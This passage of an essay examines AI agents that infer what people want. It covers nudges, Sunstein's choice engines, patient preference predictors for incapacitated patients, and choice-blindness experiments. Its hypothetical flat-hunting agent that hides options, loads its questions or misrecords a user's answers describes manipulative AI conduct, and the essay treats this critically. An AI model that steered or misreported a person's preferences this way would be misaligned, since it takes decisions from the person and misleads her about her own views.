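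Elicitation also differs from the cafeteria in what the designer can assume about people's wants. The manager who moves the fruit assumes, perhaps with good reason, that customers want to be healthy. An agent asks the flat-hunter about noise to find out how much she minds it. If its designer words the question so that most people will say "quiet", her answer is poor evidence that she wants quiet. An agent that then cites the answer to justify its choice is citing its designer's opinion, even if a quiet flat would be good for her.

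A designer may still choose a format to improve her answer. Asking about sleep before location, for example, reminds her of something people tend to forget. *Misconceptions about nudges* defends many nudges on similar grounds, arguing that information, warnings and reminders strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. A fair test of whether the designer is trying to improve her answer is whether they would keep the sleep question if it turned out to make people choose livelier streets.

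Another test is whether the influence would still work if she knew about it. Dworkin considers the view that a hidden nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop working. Some nudges work even when disclosed. He cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default was just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. An agent could tell the flat-hunter, "I ask about sleep first because people often forget it", and the question would still be useful. If it told her, "I described this street as lively because I want you to choose the other one", the description would probably stop influencing her.

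How much a loaded question matters depends partly on how strong nudges are, and estimates differ widely. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and her colleagues combined more than 400 results from over 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who was nudged would score higher on the target behaviour than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect. Maximilian Maier and others reanalysed the data the same year, allowing for journals' tendency to publish successes, and estimated an average effect of 0.04, or about 51%. The true average could be zero. But the results varied so much that some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

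We can infer little about a particular agent from these averages. Many of the studies tested a single change to a menu, form or letter, while an agent may choose every question a person answers and every flat she sees, so a small bias matters more. If each question pushes her slightly towards quiet streets, the errors will not cancel out over two hundred questions, and the agent will become more confident in the wrong goal.

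### Better off by whose judgement?

Thaler and Sunstein's standard works well when people have a clear view before the nudge. Sunstein gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor's text messages help him do what he already meant to do. The standard also works for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit and is glad when graphic warnings finally put him off smoking.

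Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how common self-control problems are. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, asking whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that "any issue" sets a very low bar, and that the question opened with "Many people believe", which itself nudges people to agree. He would rather look at how many people choose to restrain themselves. A betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that let them lock themselves out for a while, which led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users. This measure is also imperfect, because many users may have no problem, and some of those who do will avoid the button.

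The standard is hard to apply when the nudge produces the judgement. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and has limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default were an expensive plan with broad cover, she would like that too. In another of his examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation and follows his doctor's advice, whichever way the doctor frames it. Sunstein admits that the standard doesn't settle either case, and that someone has to assess directly which outcome is better for the person's welfare. He maintains that it still rules some things out. Enrolling Mary in the expensive plan would have failed the test if she had disliked it.

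Sugden thinks this concedes too little. Thomas may be content when he agrees to the operation, but shortly before surgery he could read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on how someone has just described the options, so the doctor cannot use it to decide how to describe them. The same circularity can arise for an agent. The flat-hunter may end up happy in the centre if the agent lists central flats first, and just as happy in a suburb if it lists quiet flats first. Her five-star rating would not show that the agent had listed the flats in the right order.

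A version of a person who knew everything relevant would be a useful judge of her interests only if she still cared about the same things. Thoma points out that if she herself knew all publicly available information, she might have no desire left to read or learn, and would always prefer to do something else. That preference doesn't tell us whether reading is in her interest now.

The philosopher L. A. Paul is known for her work on transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which people cannot properly imagine beforehand and which change what they want. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard in the title is indeterminate for such decisions because people might be happy either way. A woman may be glad if she becomes a parent and also glad if she does not, and in neither case will she have lived the other life. Paul and Sunstein suggest that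 looking at welfare directly may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the outcomes are comparable.

If an intervention changes what a person wants, it is unclear whether their earlier or later self should judge it. The earlier self does not know what the new life will be like, but the later self's approval is partly a product of the intervention. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero comes to love Big Brother. The later self can thank or forgive the agent, but only the earlier self can give permission in advance. If the flat-hunter knows that living with her sister's family might change what she wants, she can choose to take that risk. An agent that moves her there because it predicts she will come to like it has taken that decision from her, even if the prediction is correct.

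### Small nudges and large changes

In *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), the philosopher Lukas Beck argues that it matters how much of a person's outlook an intervention changes. He starts from the kind of argument Hausman made about Joe and the cake, which favours whichever preference fits better with the person's other attitudes. This can work in a cafeteria because moving the cake is unlikely to change how much Joe cares about his health, so that concern gives us a stable basis for judging between his preferences.

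A larger change may leave no stable attitudes by which to judge between someone's old and new preferences. Many people objected when Ljubljana planned to close its centre to cars, but approval was high after the closure. They may have learned that it was better than they feared. But Beck suggests that the closure could also have changed how much people enjoyed being outdoors or minded a slower journey. If so, people's attitudes at each time would support the preference they held then. He has no evidence that the closure changed these attitudes.

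Beck writes about public policy, but the point seems to apply to individuals too. If an agent's list affects which lamp the flat-hunter buys, her other attitudes will stay much the same, and she can use them to judge the result. If it affects where she lives for five years, it will also affect whom she sees, how she spends her evenings, and perhaps what she wants from a home. A method tested on lamps may therefore fail when an agent uses it to choose flats.

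Beck proposes treating such preferences as a range. Suppose a man would sell two football tickets for €20 when he is thinking about his career and for €30 when he is thinking about the match. He would want €100 if he mistakenly believed they were for seats. Beck would discard the mistaken price and say that using the tickets is worth between €20 and €30 to him. Policymakers may choose a value within this range based on other evidence about what is good for people, but they may not go outside it.

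This stops an agent from imposing something a person would never choose in any reasonable setting. It protects her less well when the agent creates the settings. If the agent could present almost any flat so skilfully that the flat-hunter would sometimes accept it, almost every flat would fall within her range.

### Opportunities in place of preferences

Sugden would avoid these problems by not trying to work out what people would really prefer. As Thoma describes his view, economists should advise citizens, not a planner who acts for them, and should show each citizen that a proposal is in her own interests. Under his opportunity criterion, a person is better off whenever she gains options and loses none. Nobody has to decide whether Mary's liking for the cheap plan is genuine, since what matters is that she can choose either plan.

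For the flat-hunter's agent, this would mean keeping all forty listings available to her, even if it puts six at the top. If a landlord offers the same flat with or without the right to leave after six months, and the terms are otherwise the same, the lease with that right is better, whatever she turns out to want. An agent unsure about her values therefore has good reason to look for such terms.

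But the criterion compares two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other. If the agent can hold either the quiet flat or the one near her sister, but not both, the criterion doesn't rank them. And if she has told the agent to sign for a flat by Friday, it can't fulfil its task by giving her more options. Sugden could fairly reply that she has hired the agent as she might hire a mechanic, so it is not paternalistic for the agent to choose. The agent would still have no way to choose between the flats.

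Thoma argues that one can accept Sugden's criticism of hidden, consistent preferences and still rank options. People with no settled ranking of flats may still have more basic desires, such as for light, quiet or company. Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's cautious criterion makes sense because a flat that someone picks in every setting probably serves those desires better. An agent that has to sign by Friday can use the criterion to rule out the clearly worse flats, then take any of the others.

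### Choice engines

Sunstein (2025) extends his case for nudges to AI in *Brave New World?*, proposing "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose and that the law might authorise or require. He argues that they could preserve autonomy while helping people who lack information or have biases that leave their future selves worse off. Suppose one flat costs £1,450 a month plus £150 for heating, and another costs £1,500 plus £60. A renter who looks only at the rent will take the first and pay £40 a month more. An engine that shows her both totals helps her do what she was already trying to do, and Dworkin and Shiffrin would have little to object to.

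Sunstein also thinks choice engines might nudge or even require consumers to take account of costs to other people, such as pollution. Requiring this limits consumers' freedom for the sake of others, so it is not paternalism on Dworkin's definition and needs a different justification. *Liberal AI* (2026), his more recent defence of choice engines, adds that they can respect people's dignity. He insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because different consumers care about different things.

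He acknowledges that companies might use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct, as a property website might if landlords paid it for each letting. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later version of the argument, adds that the engines may have biases of their own. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* reports his warning that "coarse" engines, which are not personalised, could repeat the faults of policies that treat everyone alike, and his concession that some paternalism remains. Personalising an engine makes it less coarse but more dependent on inference. To recommend a flat that suits a particular renter rather than the average one, the engine has to infer what that renter wants from answers that may leave this unclear.

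Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even the liberal version steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own, and that Sunstein relies on their freedom to opt out. The objection is too broad, since the renter who sees the heating bill also makes a choice she would not have made on her own, and would probably be grateful. The objection is stronger when the engine has inferred her ends. She can easily reject a flat she has seen and dislikes, but if the engine has inferred that she needs company and shows her only flats on lively streets, she has little reason to opt out, because she does not know about the quiet flat she would have preferred.

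## What may be inferred for a person who can no longer be asked?

If the flat-hunter finds out that her agent has been hiding quiet flats from her, she can tell it to stop, but some people cannot correct whoever is deciding for them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26, called S, whose heart stopped at home. An ambulance crew revived her, but the lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

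In many countries, relatives in this position should follow *substituted judgment*, deciding as the patient would have decided herself rather than as they prefer or think best. The usual argument is that S spent her adult life making her own decisions, and that treating her as she would have chosen respects the autonomy she used to have. In Enoch's terms, substituted judgment can protect her from alienation but can't give her sovereignty. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, makes a similar distinction about predictions by AI and notes that it applies equally when relatives decide.

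Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe a widely accepted order for making decisions on a patient's behalf. Relatives should first follow wishes that the patient expressed for such a situation, ideally in an advance directive, a document she wrote while she could still decide. If there are none, they should use substituted judgment, which means working out what she would have wanted from her values, past choices and remarks. If they know nothing about her values, or she never had the capacity to decide, they should do what is best for her. A great many decisions depend on somebody's guess, because many patients never write a directive and between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make an important decision when it is due.

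### How well relatives guess

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a systematic review of 16 studies that tested how well other people predict a patient's treatment choices. Researchers asked patients, for example, to imagine that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, and to say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped. A relative or other chosen person separately predicted the patient's answer. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. People whom the patient had picked to make decisions for them were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate.

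A high accuracy rate can mean little when nearly all patients give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives considered imaginary strokes, and the relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have done better. On a measure that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, the relatives scored 0.18 on this question. They scored −0.02, no better than guessing, on whether the patient would join a certain kind of drug trial.

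The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps families predict a patient's wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reaches a similar conclusion about the research. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which earlier discussion was associated with clearly better predictions, and another in which relatives did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. The kind of conversation may matter more than whether the family had one.

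Some of the errors relatives make in predicting a patient's preferences may also reflect how unsettled those preferences were. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

Funer and Hempeler quote research in which relatives who made such decisions described stress, guilt, and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. S's husband would never find out whether his guess was right, and he would have to live with his decision either way.

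### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues used American polls to write a simple rule and tested whether it could predict patients' wishes as well as relatives could. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no figures, the rule went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the individual patient, not even age or religion, so in these scenarios the relatives' knowledge of the patient gave them no measurable advantage over it.

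In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. Its designers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A doctor would enter the same kinds of facts about an incapacitated patient, and the software would estimate the chance that the patient would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler wrote that relatives and doctors could discuss the estimate, follow it unless a relative objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

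Most people seem to like the idea of a patient preference predictor, at least in the abstract. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a predictor to help if they lost capacity and 15.2% did not. Just over half of all respondents wanted their families to receive the prediction, while only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected. The question assumed that the predictor would make the family's guesses more accurate, which nobody had shown.

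### Is it wrong to decide from statistics?

In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares using the predictor to a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits a woman's car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in town. A civil court only has to find that the company's bus was more likely than not responsible, yet most American courts would not rule against the company on that figure alone. They would want evidence about this particular bus. If they are right, perhaps doctors also need more than statistics about people like the patient.

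One explanation, which Sharadin sets out but doubts, is that judging by statistics ignores a person's power to make up her own mind. It treats S as if being 26, married and a woman settled what she wants. Suppose you know that listeners to a certain radio station tend to prefer wine to beer, so you take wine to a dinner with a host who listens to it. You needn't think that the radio made her choose wine, or that she couldn't have chosen otherwise. She may feel insulted if you say "I know you listen to that station", because it sounds as though you do think that, but the insult should disappear once you explain that you only wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin concludes that anyone troubled by the bus should also be troubled by the predictor, but suspects that neither is a real problem.

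Defenders of the predictor add that a court presumes the company is not liable unless the evidence shows otherwise. A hospital often has no such presumption when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, and doing nothing is also a decision. The case for using statistics is strongest when a patient has no friends or family and has left no evidence of her wishes, because otherwise a doctor would have to guess. It's weaker for S, because if her husband remembers her talking about a relative in a coma, the prediction has to be weighed against what he remembers.

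The philosopher Stephen John objects that a prediction can also be right for the wrong reasons. An elderly Catholic may regard her faith, but not her age, as a reason to accept a treatment. If the software uses her age, the decision is made on grounds she would reject. Defenders reply that the software uses her age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it. They imagine a patient who was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it. The software has a 75% chance of matching her preference if it uses her birthplace and a 55% chance if it does not. They think using the birthplace better respects her autonomy, because the treatment becomes part of her life and the surrogate's reasoning does not. They still count her wish about the method, but as a separate consideration.

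This seems too quick, because people often count how others decide about them as part of their own affairs. Someone who forbids her doctors to use her birthplace to predict her wishes has told them something about how to treat her. Mainz, in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* (2022), bases an objection on such preferences. But the objection applies only to people who have them. Most of us have never thought about which facts software should use to predict our wishes, and would probably accept any that made the prediction better.

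### Accuracy and authorship

Sharadin also imagines a hospital that overrides an advance directive. The patient refused a certain kind of care in the directive, but 99.94% of people with the same background want it, so the ethics board decides that the patient probably wants it too. Nobody proposes using predictors in this way, but Sharadin finds it surprisingly hard to say what the patient could complain about. People make mistakes about what they want, so the prediction may be more likely than the directive to match the patient's real preference. It would also be a little odd to want doctors to follow a directive just because one wrote it.

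The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock made a point, taken up by Funer and Hempeler, that helps explain the complaint. They held that a directive is an act as well as evidence. A woman who leaves her house to her niece in a will has decided who gets it, and statistics showing that such women usually prefer their sons don't make her decision an error. In the same way, the patient who wrote the directive had settled the question. A prediction can match or even beat the directive as evidence, but the patient didn't make it, so it should carry weight only on matters she left open.

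Some patients also want a particular person to decide, whatever the result. The evidence points to a minority, though critics of predictors sometimes suggest that most people feel this way. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that 21.8% of patients still put their family's involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Other surveys have found that up to a quarter of patients would rather leave the decision to their doctors. A hospital that treats everyone alike will therefore go against the wishes of many patients.

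A stronger version of the objection gives the family a right of its own to decide. That right can't be absolute, because nobody would let a family refuse a short treatment that would give an unconscious man of 30 another fifty years of life, merely because they preferred to refuse it. Relatives may see this differently. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient. A common theme was that relatives, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

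### A model of one patient

A predictor based on similar people would show S's family what most young women of her background want. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, partly to answer the complaint that such a prediction ignores her own reasons. They would fine-tune a large language model by training it further on material by or about S, which could include her emails, blog posts, medical records and conversations with doctors. While she was well, she could have answered questionnaires or played a game that made her choose between, say, a longer life and a more independent one. After she lost capacity, her relatives could add what they knew. Developers could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

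The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. Earp and colleagues compare it to a "digital psychological twin" that her family could question. If S's writing suggested that she would want to stay on the feeding tube, the model could predict this even if most women like her would refuse. At least at first, her relatives would keep whatever legal authority they have and decide whether to use the model.

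The games would have the same weaknesses as other narrow queries, with more at stake. S might tap through twenty trade-offs in a waiting room at 25, and a year later her family would read the result as her view on whether to go on living.

No one had built such a model when Earp and colleagues proposed it, and the evidence since then is suggestive but indirect. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of software on data about 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing, but did not test a language model fine-tuned on a person's writing. The best average accuracy was 70.6%. Two of the researchers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the P4 as technically over-optimistic.

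Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind came closer to a personal model, though not on medical questions. They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a long-running American social survey. The model matched participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

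| Who or what made the prediction | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, 16 studies | Mostly life-saving treatment in imagined illnesses | 68% |
| Relatives, selected scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| Rule based on American polls | The same selected scenarios | 78.5% |
| Software by Starke and colleagues | Treatment preferences in a Swiss survey | Up to 70.6% |
| Language model with interview transcripts | Answers to a general social survey | 85% of people's own consistency |

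Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, find both results encouraging and suggest that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most relatives achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks, a model with that score would match about 68% of them (0.85 × 0.8), the same as the relatives' figure. The 70.6% result can't be compared directly with the relatives' 68% either, because the questions were different, and relatives' own accuracy rose by ten points when the scenarios were easier. A fair test would have relatives and software answer the same questions about the same patients.

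Other researchers have tested language models on artificial patients. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* describes a test in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was given one, three or five of a patient's choices between donor kidneys and predicted another. A statistical model had generated the choices of all 605 patients from the answers in a real study. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 patients generated in a similar way from the answers of people with a history of cancer. Such tests cost little and show whether a language model can pick up a pattern from a few choices. They cannot show whether it would predict the choices of a frightened person with mixed feelings, because the artificial patients have only the preferences and random variation programmed into them.

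### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that better tests would not rescue the proposal. If S's emails and records show what she would want in this situation, her family should read them. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training and so fall back on what other people want, which a personalised predictor was supposed to avoid. It may also do this in S's tone of voice, so her family could not easily tell that the content came from elsewhere.

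*The Enduring Promise* contains an example that Marchegiani could use. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that explains its prediction by citing a 1990 email in which a man, writing to a friend whose father had suffered a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive like that. They are right that the email would be relevant. But once the family has it, the email itself persuades them, and they can judge whether he meant it or was just trying to comfort a friend. Fine-tuning tends to lose such details, because the model learns from the words without keeping track of when he wrote them or to whom.

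Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search the patient's records and show relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The relatives and doctors would then interpret them. When the patient has left a clear statement, like the one in the email, showing it to them is better than giving them a prediction.

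Her dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. S may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but she may have turned down a risky operation, looked after a disabled cousin, and written two hundred messages that each give a hint of what she found bearable. A relative reading these one by one may combine them badly, and a model might do better. Experiments can settle whether it does, but they would need to compare the personal model with one that knew only her age and background, and check whether its confidence fell when her records had nothing useful in them. The retriever also has to select the relevant passages, and a family that sees six passages out of thousands can be misled by what is missing.

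Earp and colleagues accept that people present themselves selectively on social media and that a model's output can sound more certain than it should. Their general answer is that relatives and advance directives have similar faults, and that critics should compare the P4 with current practice instead of with certainty. They also reject the demand that a model understand a patient's reasons. If Grandpa said he would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery, knowing that helps even if nobody knows why.

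A more awkward problem is how to test the model, because they now say it should find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. Like Enoch, they would not let a fear of needles decide her treatment. But the usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a model could score well by predicting choices driven by that fear. To test it properly, somebody would have to decide which of her choices came from her values and which from fear.

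### Helping people decide beforehand

Funer and Hempeler think the effort to predict patients' preferences with AI is partly misdirected. They argue that if a patient's own decision is better evidence than a prediction, and is also an act of self-determination, then AI would do more good by helping people make such decisions while they can. They accept that predictors may be useful when a patient has no directive, but would prefer that more patients had one.

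Earp and colleagues reply that hospitals have promoted advance planning for decades with limited success. They cite a review by Morrison and others that found no evidence that planning affected end-of-life decisions or made patients more likely to receive care that matched their goals. Funer and Hempeler see the mixed record as a reason to build better tools. Both could be right, since a form that people fill in once and forget is a poor test of what unhurried conversation over several years might do.

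Ballantyne and Style, two commentators on the P4, make a suggestion that combines the two approaches. A predictor could draft a directive from a person's records, and she could correct and sign it while she is well. The directive would then be her decision rather than an inference. She might approve whatever the software has filled in, as people often do with defaults. It would be safer for the draft to leave the hardest questions blank, or to show her two different answers with the evidence for each.

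### Children

In substituted judgment, someone else tries to work out what a patient wanted when she was last able to decide for herself. A young child has never been able to, so there is no earlier view to recover. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) considers predicting instead what she will want when she is older.

Their main case is Hannah, who is 12 and whose heart is failing because of treatment for leukaemia. Without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant, and says she will not change her mind. The case is based on Hannah Jones, whose refusal made the news in Britain in 2008. She later accepted a transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

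Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a prediction of Hannah's future wishes could not justify substituted judgment in the adult sense. They think it could still help adults to judge what is best for her, or help her to think the decision through. If she would almost certainly come to regret refusing, that is some reason to oppose her, and if she would stand by it, that is some reason to let her refuse. Others hold that young people who are well informed have a right to be wrong, and that later regret does not show that they decided badly. Predictions would probably matter most for children like Hannah who can partly decide for themselves. For an infant, adults would go by best interests anyway. (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors to improve best-interest decisions more generally.)

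The decision can also create the preference that later justifies it. A 16-year-old boy who is a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion for sickle cell anaemia. If his doctors give it anyway, whether he would thank them at 25 may depend on whether he is still a believer, which may depend on how his community treats him after the transfusion. The problem is more severe in Hannah's case, because she could be asked later only if she had the transplant. Her later gladness is good evidence that her life was worth living, which is a strong reason to have offered the transplant again, but it doesn't show that she secretly wanted it at 12.

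### Permission given in advance

Earp and colleagues want people to say in advance whether anyone may use a predictor for them, what material it may use, and how much weight its answer should carry compared with their relatives' views. For patients who left no such instructions, Earp and colleagues list several options, ranging from consulting the relatives to using no predictor, but do not choose among them.

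Suppose S had written, "Use my emails but not my posts, and if my husband and my parents disagree, follow the prediction." She would have decided how to settle the question of the feeding tube, and doctors who followed the prediction would be carrying out that decision. The prediction would be no more accurate, though, and it would still not be her decision about the tube itself. Her instruction largely answers Mainz, because she chose the method, and partly weakens John's objection, because she accepted the kind of evidence it would use. It would help if she had first tried the predictor on questions she could answer herself, because she could then have seen where it went wrong and corrected it or refused to rely on it.

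Without such permission, the best argument for inferring S's wishes is that she can't make the decision herself, even if others refuse to infer them. Somebody will either continue the feeding or stop it, and it is better that they consider what she would want. This argument doesn't justify inferring the flat-hunter's wishes, however accurate an agent's predictions are, because the agent can ask her.

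She would be closer to S's position if she were having an operation on Thursday and a landlord wanted an answer that afternoon. On Wednesday she could tell the agent to take the best flat it found while she was under anaesthetic. Unlike S, she expects to wake up and live with the result, so before agreeing she might ask which of the forty flats it would sign for today.

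## Can the asking itself change what a person values?

Suppose the agent tells her it would sign for the quiet flat, because her answers over the past month suggest that quiet matters most to her. She has never thought of herself that way. By the time she reaches the hospital, she is telling a nurse that she has always needed quiet.

The agent may have noticed something true about her, or it may have changed her. Sometimes the wording of a question shifts only her answer to that question, just as an irrelevant number can raise what people offer for a keyboard. The agent then has a wrong figure, but she hasn't changed. Her answer may also affect what she says next week, because she remembers giving it and has explained it to someone. Over months, an agent that acts on her answers may change her through what it shows her and how it describes her.

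### Defending an answer one never gave

Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied what happens when people receive a false record of their own answers. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain why they chose it. Most people did so without noticing the swap, a failure the researchers call *choice blindness*.

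Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral attitudes. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. Part of the first page was a loose slip that stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page. This exposed the same statements with some of the meanings reversed, for example by changing "forbidden" to "permitted", while the ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now the opposite of what they had said.

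Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, including some they claimed to have noticed only when the researchers questioned them afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. People with stronger views on a statement noticed more often, but even those who had rated it 1 or 9 missed the reversal almost a third of the time. Three raters, who did not know which answers had changed, read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

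Some participants may have been too polite to object, although they could easily have said they had misread the question, as those who noticed usually did. Arguing for an answer they didn't give also doesn't prove that they had no view. Many people can see both sides of an argument about surveillance and will describe whichever side they think they took.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar trick, used late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While 113 people answered 12 questions that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy that favoured the other side and stuck it over their answers. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them to show which coalition they agreed with, and 92% accepted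 a score that put them on the opposite side.

Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale. In a group whose answers the experimenter left alone, intentions moved less than 2 points on average. About 10% of the misled participants switched sides, and 19% went from a clear intention to being undecided. Hall and colleagues also report that 48% were open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.

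The false score resembles the profile that an agent might show the flat-hunter, since both summarise what a person thinks and appear to come from her own answers. But the effect on voting may not be general. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they did not report the alteration, so they may have noticed more than they said.

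### Does the change last?

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with political statements. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read out their answers, and the others also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. The researchers waited a week before telling them that the software had changed their answers.

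The table shows how often people later took the opposite side from the one they had originally taken.

| When they answered again | Altered answers they had accepted | Unaltered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes later, experiment 1 | 73% | 11% |
| Minutes later, experiment 2 | 67% | 13% |
| A week later, experiment 1 | 41% | 12% |
| A week later, experiment 2 | 47% | 17% |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to answers they were less sure of, which may have been more likely to drift anyway. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, whether or not people noticed the change. By that comparison, the trick had shifted people's answers after a week by about 5 points out of 100 in the first experiment and about 7 in the second. This is a modest effect, but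 it came from a single conversation.

Explaining a false answer increased its influence. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had to argue for it moved about 10 points further than those who only read it out. Explaining a true answer made no clear difference, and unaltered answers hardly moved on average. So asking the flat-hunter whether she likes quiet, and why, may do little to change her if the agent records her answer correctly. The risk of changing her is greater if the agent gets her answer wrong and then asks her to explain it. This can happen by accident if the agent misreads why she turned down a flat.

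There are two reasons to be cautious about this reassurance. First, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, as many of the flat-hunter's are. Second, Strandberg and colleagues studied political issues that participants had probably thought about before, whereas an agent may ask the flat-hunter about things that are new to her.

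A person may also repeat a false answer because she misremembers what she said, even though her values haven't changed. *Self-delivered misinformation* applied the trick to people's memories. When people missed a change to their answers, 68% of their later answers moved to match it, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. Strandberg and colleagues mention an experiment with faces in which the effect on preferences disappeared after a week. *Depolarizing American voters* reports only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily". To establish a change in values, researchers would need to follow people for longer and look at what they do as well as what they say.

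The same failure to notice occurs when people judge AI systems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI-written answers and sometimes showed them the one they had rejected when asking for their reasons. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person rejected a passage that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" when it was presented as their choice. When asked later, 40% of participants said they had been aware of something, and probably few cared much about the texts. The experiment shows that an agent cannot check its record of the flat-hunter's choice by asking her to justify it, because she may give a good reason for a choice she never made. It doesn't show that anybody's values changed.

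### Teaching people to answer the way the software expects

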